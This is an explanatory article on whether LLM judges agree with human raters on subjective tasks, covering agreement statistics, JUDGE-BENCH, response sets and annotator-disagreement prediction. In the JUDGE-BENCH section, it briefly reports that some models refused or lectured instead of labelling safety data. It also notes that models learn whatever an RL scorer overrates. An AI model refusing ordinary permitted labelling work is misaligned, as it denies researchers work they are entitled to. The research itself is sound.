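# Can language models reliably judge subjective and culture-specific tasks?

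## How a language model judges text and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, labels or compares texts in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges on chatbot replies, translations, essays, jokes and social media comments. Some of these tasks have a right answer that anyone could look up. A judge's reliability is most in doubt on tasks where careful people disagree, or where only a doctor, a lawyer or someone who grew up in a particular culture can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with ratings that people have already given the same items. The result depends a good deal on who those people were and which statistic the researchers use.

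### What goes in and what comes out

The model's input is an ordinary prompt containing the item, instructions that describe the task, and often a rubric (written criteria with a scale for each). Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score funny acronyms that people had made up with a chatbot's help. Their prompt repeated the instructions those people had received, including three sample acronyms, and listed four criteria to score from 1 to 5: amusement, novelty, coherence and benignness. For amusement, 1 meant "Not funny at all" and 5 meant "Extremely funny", with the scores in between left undefined. GPT-5 had to return only numbers in a fixed format so that a program could read them. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers had it score everything three times and averaged the results.

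Where a correct answer exists, the prompt can include it as a reference. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave their judges a trivia question, the accepted answers and another model's reply, and asked for a one-word verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to grade maths answers. Without a reference, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out independently beforehand.

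A model may score one text or choose between two, usually with a tie allowed. Direct comparison picks up small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six chatbots to 190 for twenty. Judges also tend to favour answers in a certain position, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. A judge can also mark passages, such as the errors in a translation. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) mention this format in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* but did not test it.

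The main reason to use a language model as a judge is that human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human raters. Three years later, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 model judges in five weeks. A model can also explain each verdict, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its verdict that way.

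Developers also use these scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a reward model trained on human preferences or an LLM judge with a rubric. Scoring mistakes do more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

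### What a disagreement means

Trivia answers are easy to check. In a study by Thakur and colleagues, three people marked 1,200 of them, and each agreed with the majority verdict about 98.5% of the time. When raters agree this closely, a language model judge that disagrees with them is almost certainly wrong.

Labels for whether a comment is offensive or an acronym is funny are subjective, meaning that careful people can disagree about them without either being mistaken. Researchers still often use the majority vote as the "gold label", which counts the minority's honest view as an error. A later section covers ways to test a judge without a gold label.

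Other questions have an answer that most people don't know, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient with failing kidneys or whether a phrase belongs in a Korean letter of condolence. A judge can agree with ordinary raters on these questions when both are wrong, so its accuracy can only be measured against the answers of experts or native members of the culture.

### The statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which judge and rater give the same label. It misleads when one label is rare. Suppose people call 10 of 100 comments offensive. A judge that flags none of them agrees with people on 90%, and it has found nothing. Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the agreement that chance would produce:

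$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that flags nothing, $p_e$ is 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, which equals $p_o$, so κ is 0.

Another judge flags 10 comments, 6 of them correctly. It agrees with people on those 6 and on the 86 that neither side flagged, so its raw agreement is 92%. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and κ is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. This judge is moderately good, but its raw agreement is only two percentage points higher than that of the useless judge.

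Three further measures treat the human labels as correct and show which errors a judge makes. Precision is the share of items flagged by the judge that people also flagged, and recall is the share of items flagged by people that the judge also flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The table adds a judge that flags freely. It flags 20 comments, 9 of them correctly.

| Judge | Agreement | κ | Precision | Recall | F1 |
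|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags none | 90% | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Flags 10, 6 rightly | 92% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flags 20, 9 rightly | 88% | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The judge in the last row has the lowest percent agreement of the three, but a moderator who wants to miss as little as possible would still pick it.

Real data show the same pattern. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agreed on 90.8% of verdicts, but κ was only 0.453. On a second dataset they agreed less often (83.7%), yet κ was higher (0.491). Researchers often describe κ in words, and *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gives the usual bands, in which 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and anything above that is "substantial". These bands are a convention and don't establish whether a judge is good enough for a given use.

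κ has a flaw of its own, which led Thakur and colleagues to drop it for a relative, Scott's π. κ works out chance agreement from each side's own totals, so a judge's habit of flagging too much or too little partly disappears into the baseline. Scott's π pools the totals first. On the example above it gives the judge that flags nothing −0.05 instead of 0. The two measures come out close together when agreement is high.

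For graded scores, researchers generally report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the judge's scores and people's scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's ρ measures how similarly they rank the items. Neither changes if the judge adds the same amount to every score. If people give four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4 points out of 5 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the judge scores every story one point higher than people do. A judge's tendency to score higher than people is called leniency.

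Thakur and colleagues tested nine models on trivia questions and compared several ways of grading the answers with human grading. A crude program that only checked whether the accepted answer appeared in the reply had a mediocre π of 0.64, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (ρ = 0.99) because it marked them all down consistently. Meanwhile, some judges with over 90% agreement gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. The correct order is enough for a leaderboard, but applying a pass mark or counting harmful replies also requires accurate scores.

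Studies differ in which of these measures they use, so their main results often can't be compared. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of one field, lists nine measures in common use.

A judge's agreement with people is usually compared with the human ceiling, the level at which human raters agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable dynamics in AI, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge agreed with six people on 86.7% of yes-or-no labels (κ = 0.71), and pairs of those people agreed with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). By that standard the judge is nearly as good as another person, though the human figure rests on only 90 comparisons. A judge can also score above the ceiling, because averaging several raters cancels out some of their individual quirks, and a judge may match the average better than any one rater matches another. A fair test compares the judge and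 a person with the same reference.

### The early case for judges

The practice became popular with a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six chatbots. They then asked people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 also agreed 87% of the time with votes from ordinary users of Chatbot Arena, a public website. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong language model can approximate human preferences about as well as another human can.

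These figures leave out ties. Counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from over 80% to 66%, still slightly above the 63% rate at which people agreed with one another. Agreement also depended on how far apart the two chatbots were in quality, rising from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for pairs where one was much better.

Norman and colleagues reran MT-Bench in spring 2026 with 21 judges, including models released that year. Percent agreement was between 79% and 85%, while κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement would mean a κ of about 0.78. Their percentages exclude items that people called a tie, and their κ apparently includes them, so ties probably account for most of the difference. If so, judges and people mostly agree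 on which answer is better when people see a difference, but disagree more often about whether there is one.

### JUDGE-BENCH

Bavaresco and colleagues combined 20 existing datasets of human ratings into JUDGE-BENCH, which has over 70,000 items ranging from the grammar of single sentences to translations, summaries, recipes and medical safety. They ran 11 models on these items, mostly with the instructions the human raters had received, and measured agreement with the human ratings using κ for labels and Spearman's ρ for graded scores. They also estimated how well a single rater matches the pooled human judgment where several people had rated each item.

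GPT-4o did best overall, with average κ and ρ of 0.28 and 0.50. But its individual results varied very widely, as a selection of them shows.

| What the raters judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply follows an instruction (LLMBar, natural items) | κ | 0.84 | not given |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent (QAGS) | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |
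| Quality of recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Plausibility of a reply in a phone call (Switchboard) | ρ | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| English–German translation (2020) | ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of chat replies (Topical Chat) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The tasks' difficulty for people explains only part of this. On Topical Chat, a single rater matched the others tolerably well, but GPT-4o did not. On the safety data, GPT-4o had a κ of −0.24, which means its labels agreed with the raters' less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues partly attribute the safety results to the models' safety training, which led some models to refuse or lecture instead of giving a label. They replaced such replies with random labels, but random labels only pull κ towards zero, so they don't explain a negative value.

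Agreement also varied with the property being judged. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest to people on acceptability and verbosity, while two Mixtral models came closest on coherence and consistency. Every model agreed poorly with people on how engaging a text was. More recent models show a similar spread within a single task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three LLM judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement (κ) was 0.97 for the criterion "No Referral" and 0.34 for "Embellishes". Judging whether a reply embellishes takes more interpretation than judging whether it refers the user to help.

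On graded scores, all 11 models agreed more with non-expert raters than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts attend to surface features, as the models do, while experts apply stricter criteria. But experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so the experts may simply have had harder material. On DICES-350, a safety dataset with both expert and crowd labels, GPT-4o's agreement with the two groups was nearly the same (κ of −0.20 and −0.22). The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine output, which is what most model judges are used to assess. This comparison also involves different datasets, so the type of text may not explain the gap.

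All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, several generations back, though their age seems to matter more for some tasks than others. Norman and colleagues also ran a separate test with a confusingly similar name, JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct verdicts. On that test, κ rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, κ was 0.45 for GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6. The older results are therefore a poor guide to how well current models judge answers that can be checked, but perhaps still a fair guide to how well they judge matters of preference. Scores on MT-Bench may have changed so little partly because individual human votes are too noisy for any judge to match them much better.

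### A recent case of near-human agreement

The acronyms came from an experiment by Morabito and colleagues on whether people rate a chatbot by its reputation. Each of the 162 participants used one of six models to recreate a target image, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results. To validate its scores, three people per task scored 54 submissions with the same rubrics. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation was ρ = 0.301 between GPT-5's scores and the human scores, and 0.298 among the human scorers.

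The apparent parity comes from averaging unlike results, and from comparing GPT-5 with the mean of three raters while comparing the raters only with one another in pairs. The mean is easier to match than a single rater. The last column below estimates how well a fourth person would match the mean if that person agreed with the three raters as much as they agree with each other.

| Task | Person with person | GPT-5 with mean of three | Fourth person with mean of three (estimate) |
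|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.387 | 0.575 | about 0.50 |
| Job message | 0.280 | 0.171 | about 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | about 0.33 |

GPT-5 agreed with the human raters at least as well as a person would on the images, where everyone could see the target, but less than half as well on the two open-ended tasks. With 54 submissions per task, any of these correlations could easily be off by 0.1 or more. For the job messages, GPT-5 was also given the job description while the raters were not, which may have lowered its agreement with them. It scored more leniently than people did, averaging 3.85 against their 3.52 for work made with GPT models and 3.56 against their 3.40 for work made with Claude models. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the participants' messages into commands and collaboration. It agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other, with a κ of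 0.27 against 0.51.

The validation supports trusting GPT-5 to judge how close an image came to its target. It gives much weaker support for trusting GPT-5's score for a single acronym. The human raters barely agreed on acronyms either, so even a judge that matched them as closely as their disagreement allowed would barely help a developer predict whether the next reader will laugh. Averages over many submissions are steadier, and GPT-5's average scores rose with the capability of the model that had helped people. The rise was clear only for job messages and acronyms, the tasks on which GPT-5 and people agreed least. The stronger models may have helped people write better, or GPT-5 may reward something in their style that people don't much care about. The human scores are too few and too scattered to tell which.

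## Testing a judge when people disagree about the right answer

Suppose ten people rate two comments for toxicity. All ten call the first comment toxic, but only six call the second toxic. A majority vote makes "toxic" the correct label for both. A judge that labels the second comment "not toxic" then loses as much credit as one that gets the first wrong, although four of the ten people gave the same answer. Disagreement also makes accuracy scores hard to interpret. A person picked at random from the ten matches the majority on the second comment only 60% of the time, so 70% accuracy could be excellent on comments that divide people and poor on comments where most people agree.

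The vote also depends on who takes part. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes a system by Gordon and colleagues that lets content moderators choose whose judgments an automated filter should follow. Moderators chose a more diverse group than the full pool of raters, and this changed 14% of decisions about toxicity.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. A rater misreads a comment or clicks the wrong button, and would answer differently after a more careful reading. A majority vote handles this well because random mistakes tend to cancel out.

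Other disagreement comes from the item or the instructions. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An item is ambiguous when raters lack the context to tell what the speaker meant, and instructions are vague when they define a concept poorly. "That's sick" may be praise or disgust, depending on the comment it answers. Whether sarcasm about a politician is "toxic" depends on how the instructions define the word. More context or a tighter definition would settle many of these cases.

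People can also have the same context and accept the same definition but still disagree, for instance over whether a joke about a religion demeans believers. Better instructions don't remove this kind of disagreement, and a majority vote only shows which side had more raters in the pool.

A six-to-four split looks the same in the data whichever of these causes produced it. Keeping the whole label distribution, instead of only the most common label, preserves the split, and the next section covers how well models predict it. But the distribution still doesn't show how many of the ten raters thought both answers were defensible.

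### Forced choice and response sets

Most rating tasks are forced choice, meaning the rater must pick one option. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. They call the marked options a response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only "yes", only "no", and both. A forced choice records only "yes" or "no", so it loses information about whether the rater also considered the other option reasonable.

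Their model of a rating has three stages. Each rater starts with a stable response set, the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully. Carelessness may then add or drop an option. Finally, the forced choice reduces whatever is left to a single answer. For one item, in matrix form:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

Here $\theta^*$ lists the share of raters with each stable response set. $E$ holds the probabilities that carelessness turns one response set into another, and $F$ holds the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each option. $O$ lists the share of forced-choice answers that each option receives. Most datasets contain only forced-choice answers.

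Take a comment that 40% of raters consider only "toxic", 40% only "not toxic", and 20% either. Assume that nobody is careless, so $E$ changes nothing, and that people who accept both answers pick "not toxic" when they have to choose:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.4\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The data then show 40% "toxic" and 60% "not toxic". An LLM judge can also have a distribution, because its answers vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. Suppose judge A's response sets, over many runs, match people's exactly, but it picks "toxic" when it finds both answers reasonable. Judge B never finds both reasonable.

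| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Forced choice "toxic" | Response set includes "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Judge A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Judge A's response sets are identical to people's, but with forced choices and a 50% threshold for calling a comment toxic, it reaches the opposite verdict. Judge B looks perfect on forced choices because its choices match people's exactly, yet it accepts "toxic" in 40% of runs, while people accept it 60% of the time. Judge B therefore ranks higher on forced choices, and judge A ranks higher on response sets. Forced choices alone are not enough to discover this, since many different mixtures of response sets produce the same 40–60 split.

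Response sets also change what a threshold means. With a 50% threshold, a platform would remove this comment even though only 40% of people call it toxic when they have to choose one label. A platform that wants to remove less could require 70% of raters to include "toxic", and judge A would still agree with people. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy decision, which seems right, but it means response sets don't determine which comments are toxic.

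### How much the measure changes the choice of judge

Guerdan and colleagues first tested their argument with five commercial models rating toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one selected with response sets. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. In that version, the largest gap between the two selection methods is 31%.

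"Worse" here means worse at two practical tasks, content filtering and prevalence estimation. In content filtering, the judge should allow or block the same outputs as people would. In prevalence estimation, it should find the same proportion of, say, toxic outputs in a chatbot's replies as people do. A judge can estimate prevalence well while misjudging many individual outputs, if it wrongly flags about as many as it misses.

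Guerdan and colleagues had the judges answer each item ten times in each format to see how each judge turned response sets into forced choices. The key quantity is the probability that a judge that picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. This varied widely across judges, from 0.10 to 0.53, when they judged whether summaries were fluent. For the people in the worked example it is one third, because 20 of the 60 who chose "not toxic" also accepted "toxic".

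On the same fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure of the distance between label distributions, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. In another example, from the notes Guerdan and colleagues published with their code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under forced choice.

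The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the probability that a person who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one, using the range they had measured in the judges. Their results therefore show that standard validation can pick a poor judge if people resolve borderline cases in certain ways, but not how often people do so. Their model also assumes that all raters with the same response set for an item are equally likely to choose a given option from it, which may not hold if some raters are more cautious than others.

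The damage also depends on the measure. Scores based on majority votes, such as accuracy and κ, selected poor judges even when few people accepted both answers. Among measures that compare whole label distributions, the best was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, which did almost as well as response sets until that probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The same divergence in the other direction did worse. The notes published with the code recommend a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the best fallback for existing data isn't settled.

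The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The question then has as many options as response sets, so a forced choice loses no information. Where that isn't practical, researchers can collect response sets for a small sample. In the simulations, about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to choose a judge nearly as well as collecting response sets for every item would. Marking all reasonable answers might be quicker than struggling to choose between yes and no, though with many options it probably takes longer.

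### The alternative annotator test

Even a well-chosen measure leaves open how high a score is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with individual raters instead of with a fixed pass mark. Their test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
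2. Count how often the model matches the others at least as well as that rater does, and how often the rater matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than the rater's proportion minus an allowance, ε. If so, the model "wins" against that rater.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

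For numerical scores, the distance from the other raters' scores replaces the share of matching labels.

The model gets an allowance because it is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance, ε, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that, over 100 items, the model matches the others better on 15, the rater matches them better on 20, and 65 are ties. The model is then at least as good on 80 items and the rater on 85. With an allowance of 0.2 the model wins against this rater, but with 0.1 it doesn't, because a gap of 5 points isn't significantly smaller than 10. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower price, and the allowance is largest where the model replaces an expert. That makes economic sense, but in medicine or law a user may care more about the errors than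 about the saving.

Calderon and colleagues ran six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting. At least five of the six models passed on restaurant reviews and on yes-or-no questions about how climate articles frame their subject. None passed on MT-Bench.

Comparing a judge with individual raters can reverse the impression that its accuracy gives. On a dataset about how two associated words are related, GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of items but still passed, because pairs of people agreed on only 33%. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed. But the MT-Bench raters had labelled only about 82 items each, which makes a win harder to establish.

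Results also differed within datasets. All the models tested passed when judging colour features in images of skin lesions, but they struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. When judging replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the ten qualities. Calderon and colleagues note that the harder qualities often called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. An overall pass can therefore hide failures on the qualities a developer cares about.

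Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their scoring always predicts the majority vote, or the average where raters give numbers, so the test keeps this feature of the gold label. When raters choose labels, a model that predicts the majority ties with a left-out rater who agrees with the majority and beats one who disagrees, because the majority label matches more of the remaining raters. The test gives a fairer pass mark than accuracy does, but it doesn't reward a model for representing the minority.

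It also has the same problem with forced choices when raters can give only one label. In the worked example, judge A would usually lose to raters with the same response sets, only because it resolves borderline cases differently.

### Testing newer models with changing groups of raters

Crowd workers often label a few items and leave, so many datasets have no fixed group of raters to leave out one by one. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version of the test that needs only several labels per item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after, repeating this many times with random samples of items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, corrects for chance but can handle more than two raters. The model passes if replacing a person with it increases disagreement (1 − α) by significantly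 less than 10%.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

The effect of replacing a human rater with a model depended more on the task than on how closely people agreed. On ratings of persuasiveness, human agreement was 0.31, and replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was much higher, at 0.90, but even the best model lowered it to 0.61. On moral judgments of everyday situations, where human agreement was 0.38, all three Gemini models raised it to between 0.43 and 0.45, so subjectivity alone doesn't rule out replacing a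 rater.

One dataset allowed a direct check of the test because its images had known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human rater passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This supports the test for tasks with a correct answer, but it can't show that a pass means the same thing when models judge irony or offence.

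When people hardly agree, a model answering at random can pass the test. Two of the three pairs of labels on each item include the replaced label, so a random model cuts agreement by about two thirds. If human agreement is 0.30, the loss is about 0.20, which exceeds the allowance of 0.07, so the model fails, but if human agreement is 0.05, the loss of about 0.03 is within the allowance of nearly 0.10. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level.

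### When all the raters come from one group

Both tests compare the model with the people the researchers recruited. If those people all come from one country, age group or profession, a model can agree with them more closely than any of them agrees with the others, yet poorly predict how people outside that group would judge the same text. Recruiting more people from the same group makes the result more precise but doesn't fix this. The tests also don't reveal a prejudice that the model and all the raters share.

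Adding a few people from another group may not help much either. Suppose a pool has eight raters from one group and two from another, the groups disagree on many comments, and the model follows the larger group. When the researchers leave out one of the two minority raters, most of the remaining nine agree with the model rather than with that rater, which counts towards a pass. Omar and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of their own test. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, while models that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

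They propose two variants for researchers who want a judge to represent different views. In one, researchers run the test separately within each group and can require the model to pass in all of them. This variant needs at least three labels per item from every group, so the number of labels required rises quickly with the number of groups. Researchers also have to decide in advance which differences matter. A later section covers how far models' labels follow particular demographic groups.

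The other variant needs no information about groups. It fails a model that raises or lowers agreement too much. Raising agreement counts against a model because a judge that always sides with the majority makes people look more united than they are. In 49 of the 71 passes in the main experiments, agreement was higher with the model than among people alone. Omar and colleagues consider such a model better than another rater from the same pool, which is reasonable if the aim is one label per item. In a study of how people differ, the same increase could be a reason to reject the model.

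## Predicting disagreement over emotion, offence and hate speech

A language model can predict the majority label for a comment without predicting how many people would disagree with that label. Suppose 60% of raters call a comment hateful and 40% don't. A model that answers "hateful" with 100% confidence is right about the majority. But anyone who reads that 100% as the share of raters who would call the comment hateful will think the comment is clear-cut. A moderation team that uses the model to find contested comments will miss this one.

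### Two measures of predicted disagreement

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, used two measures of how well models predict such splits. For a yes-or-no label, $p_d$ is the share of raters who say "yes" to item $d$, and $\hat p_d$ is the share the model predicts. The variance $p_d(1-p_d)$ is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when raters split evenly. Variance correlation is Pearson's r between the human variances and the predicted ones:

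$$\text{VarCorr} = \operatorname{Corr}\big(p_d(1-p_d),\ \hat p_d(1-\hat p_d)\big)$$

A high value means that the model predicts the most disagreement where people disagree most. Distributional distance is the average gap between the two shares over all $|D|$ items, so lower is better:

$$\text{Distance} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|p_d-\hat p_d|$$

Three invented comments show how a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Each percentage is the share of raters who call that comment hateful.

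| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 | Comment 3 | Variance correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 50% | | |
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 45% | 40% | 35% | −0.91 | 0.10 |

Model A ranks the comments correctly by how much they divide people, but it gets the majority view wrong on the first two. Model B's percentages are closer on average, but it predicts the most disagreement on the comment that divides people least. Model A would be better for picking comments to review, and model B for estimating how many people find the average comment hateful.

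### What helps a model predict a split

Ni and colleagues built five tasks from existing human judgements. One used posts from the social network Gab labelled for hate speech, and another used pairs of chatbot replies that people had compared for helpfulness. The other three used Reddit comments labelled for emotion, with a yes-or-no question each for positive, negative and ambiguous emotion. For each task they drew 1,000 random items and 200 divided ones, on which at least two raters dissented and made up between a third and a half of all raters.

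They combined five model sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), with three kinds of reasoning, prompts with or without five worked examples, and two ways of getting a percentage. This gives 60 possible set-ups, but they skipped the more expensive way of getting a percentage for the largest models. Every prompt included the dataset's original labelling guidelines and asked the model to consider why people might disagree.

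Researchers can ask a model directly what percentage of raters would say "yes", or ask it ten times for the most likely label and count the answers. The direct question did better in 95% of comparisons on variance correlation and 98% on distance for the divided items. Repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label. This makes sense because a model that is confident about which label the majority would choose gives that label all ten times, even if it would have estimated the minority at 40% when asked directly.

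The three reasoning setups were chat models answering immediately, the same chat models reasoning step by step first, and reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and code. The reasoning models tested were DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it, each paired with a chat model built on the same base. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the chat models' distance in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on divided ones. On the divided items, the R1 models beat their chat counterparts in only 18% of comparisons.

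The averages across model sizes put that 18% in perspective. These are distances on the divided items, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, step by step | R1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
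| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The R1 models did worse on all five tasks than chat models that reasoned step by step, but better on four than chat models that answered immediately. They lost most of their advantage over the models that answered immediately when the prompt included worked examples.

Every average in the table is worse than a model would get by answering "50%" to everything. The human share on divided items is always between a third and two thirds, so that answer would be off by at most 0.167, and all the averages are above that. A model can also score well on divided items by hedging on everything, so this distance doesn't measure whether the model distinguishes contested items from clear ones.

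Variance correlation on the random items does test this, and the R1 models showed no clear deficit on it. Without worked examples, they averaged slightly higher than step-by-step chat models on four of the five tasks (0.374 against 0.363 on hate speech, for example). Their predicted shares on random items were also closer to the human shares in 62% of comparisons. One possible explanation is that R1 models give more extreme percentages, which makes them more accurate on the many items where people agree and less accurate on the few where people don't. Ni and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning harms the prediction of disagreement, but their results support that mainly for items already known to be divided.

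Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of set-ups, but they did better on distance for divided items in only 57%. On negative emotion, variance correlation fell as model size increased, in all six combinations of reasoning and prompting. Worked examples improved results on random hate speech items but worsened them on chatbot preferences.

Training on human labels helped more reliably. Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa-V3, a small language model, on thousands of items with several labels each. It reached a variance correlation of 0.55 on hate speech and 0.53 on negative emotion, compared with 0.46 and 0.44 for the best large models. On chatbot preferences, however, DeBERTa-V3 reached only 0.02, compared with 0.23 for the best large model.

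### Is reasoning training to blame?

To explain the R1 models' results, Ni and colleagues read the responses to 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's responses considered people with different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on maths and code, where each problem has one right answer, makes models focus on the uncontroversial parts of a prompt.

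This is plausible, but 40 responses can't establish it, and the written reasoning may not have determined the percentage. DeepSeek trained the four smaller R1 models to imitate R1's output and didn't apply reinforcement learning to them directly, so it may have affected them only indirectly, through the way of reasoning they picked up from R1. The length of the reasoning seems to matter little, since forcing the models to continue after they had finished rarely made a significant difference.

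*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer reasoning models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss-20b, on a different task. The models had to judge, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had answered each item. For nearly every model, reasoning brought the probabilities it gave to the possible answers closer to the shares of people who chose them, even in some cases where accuracy fell.

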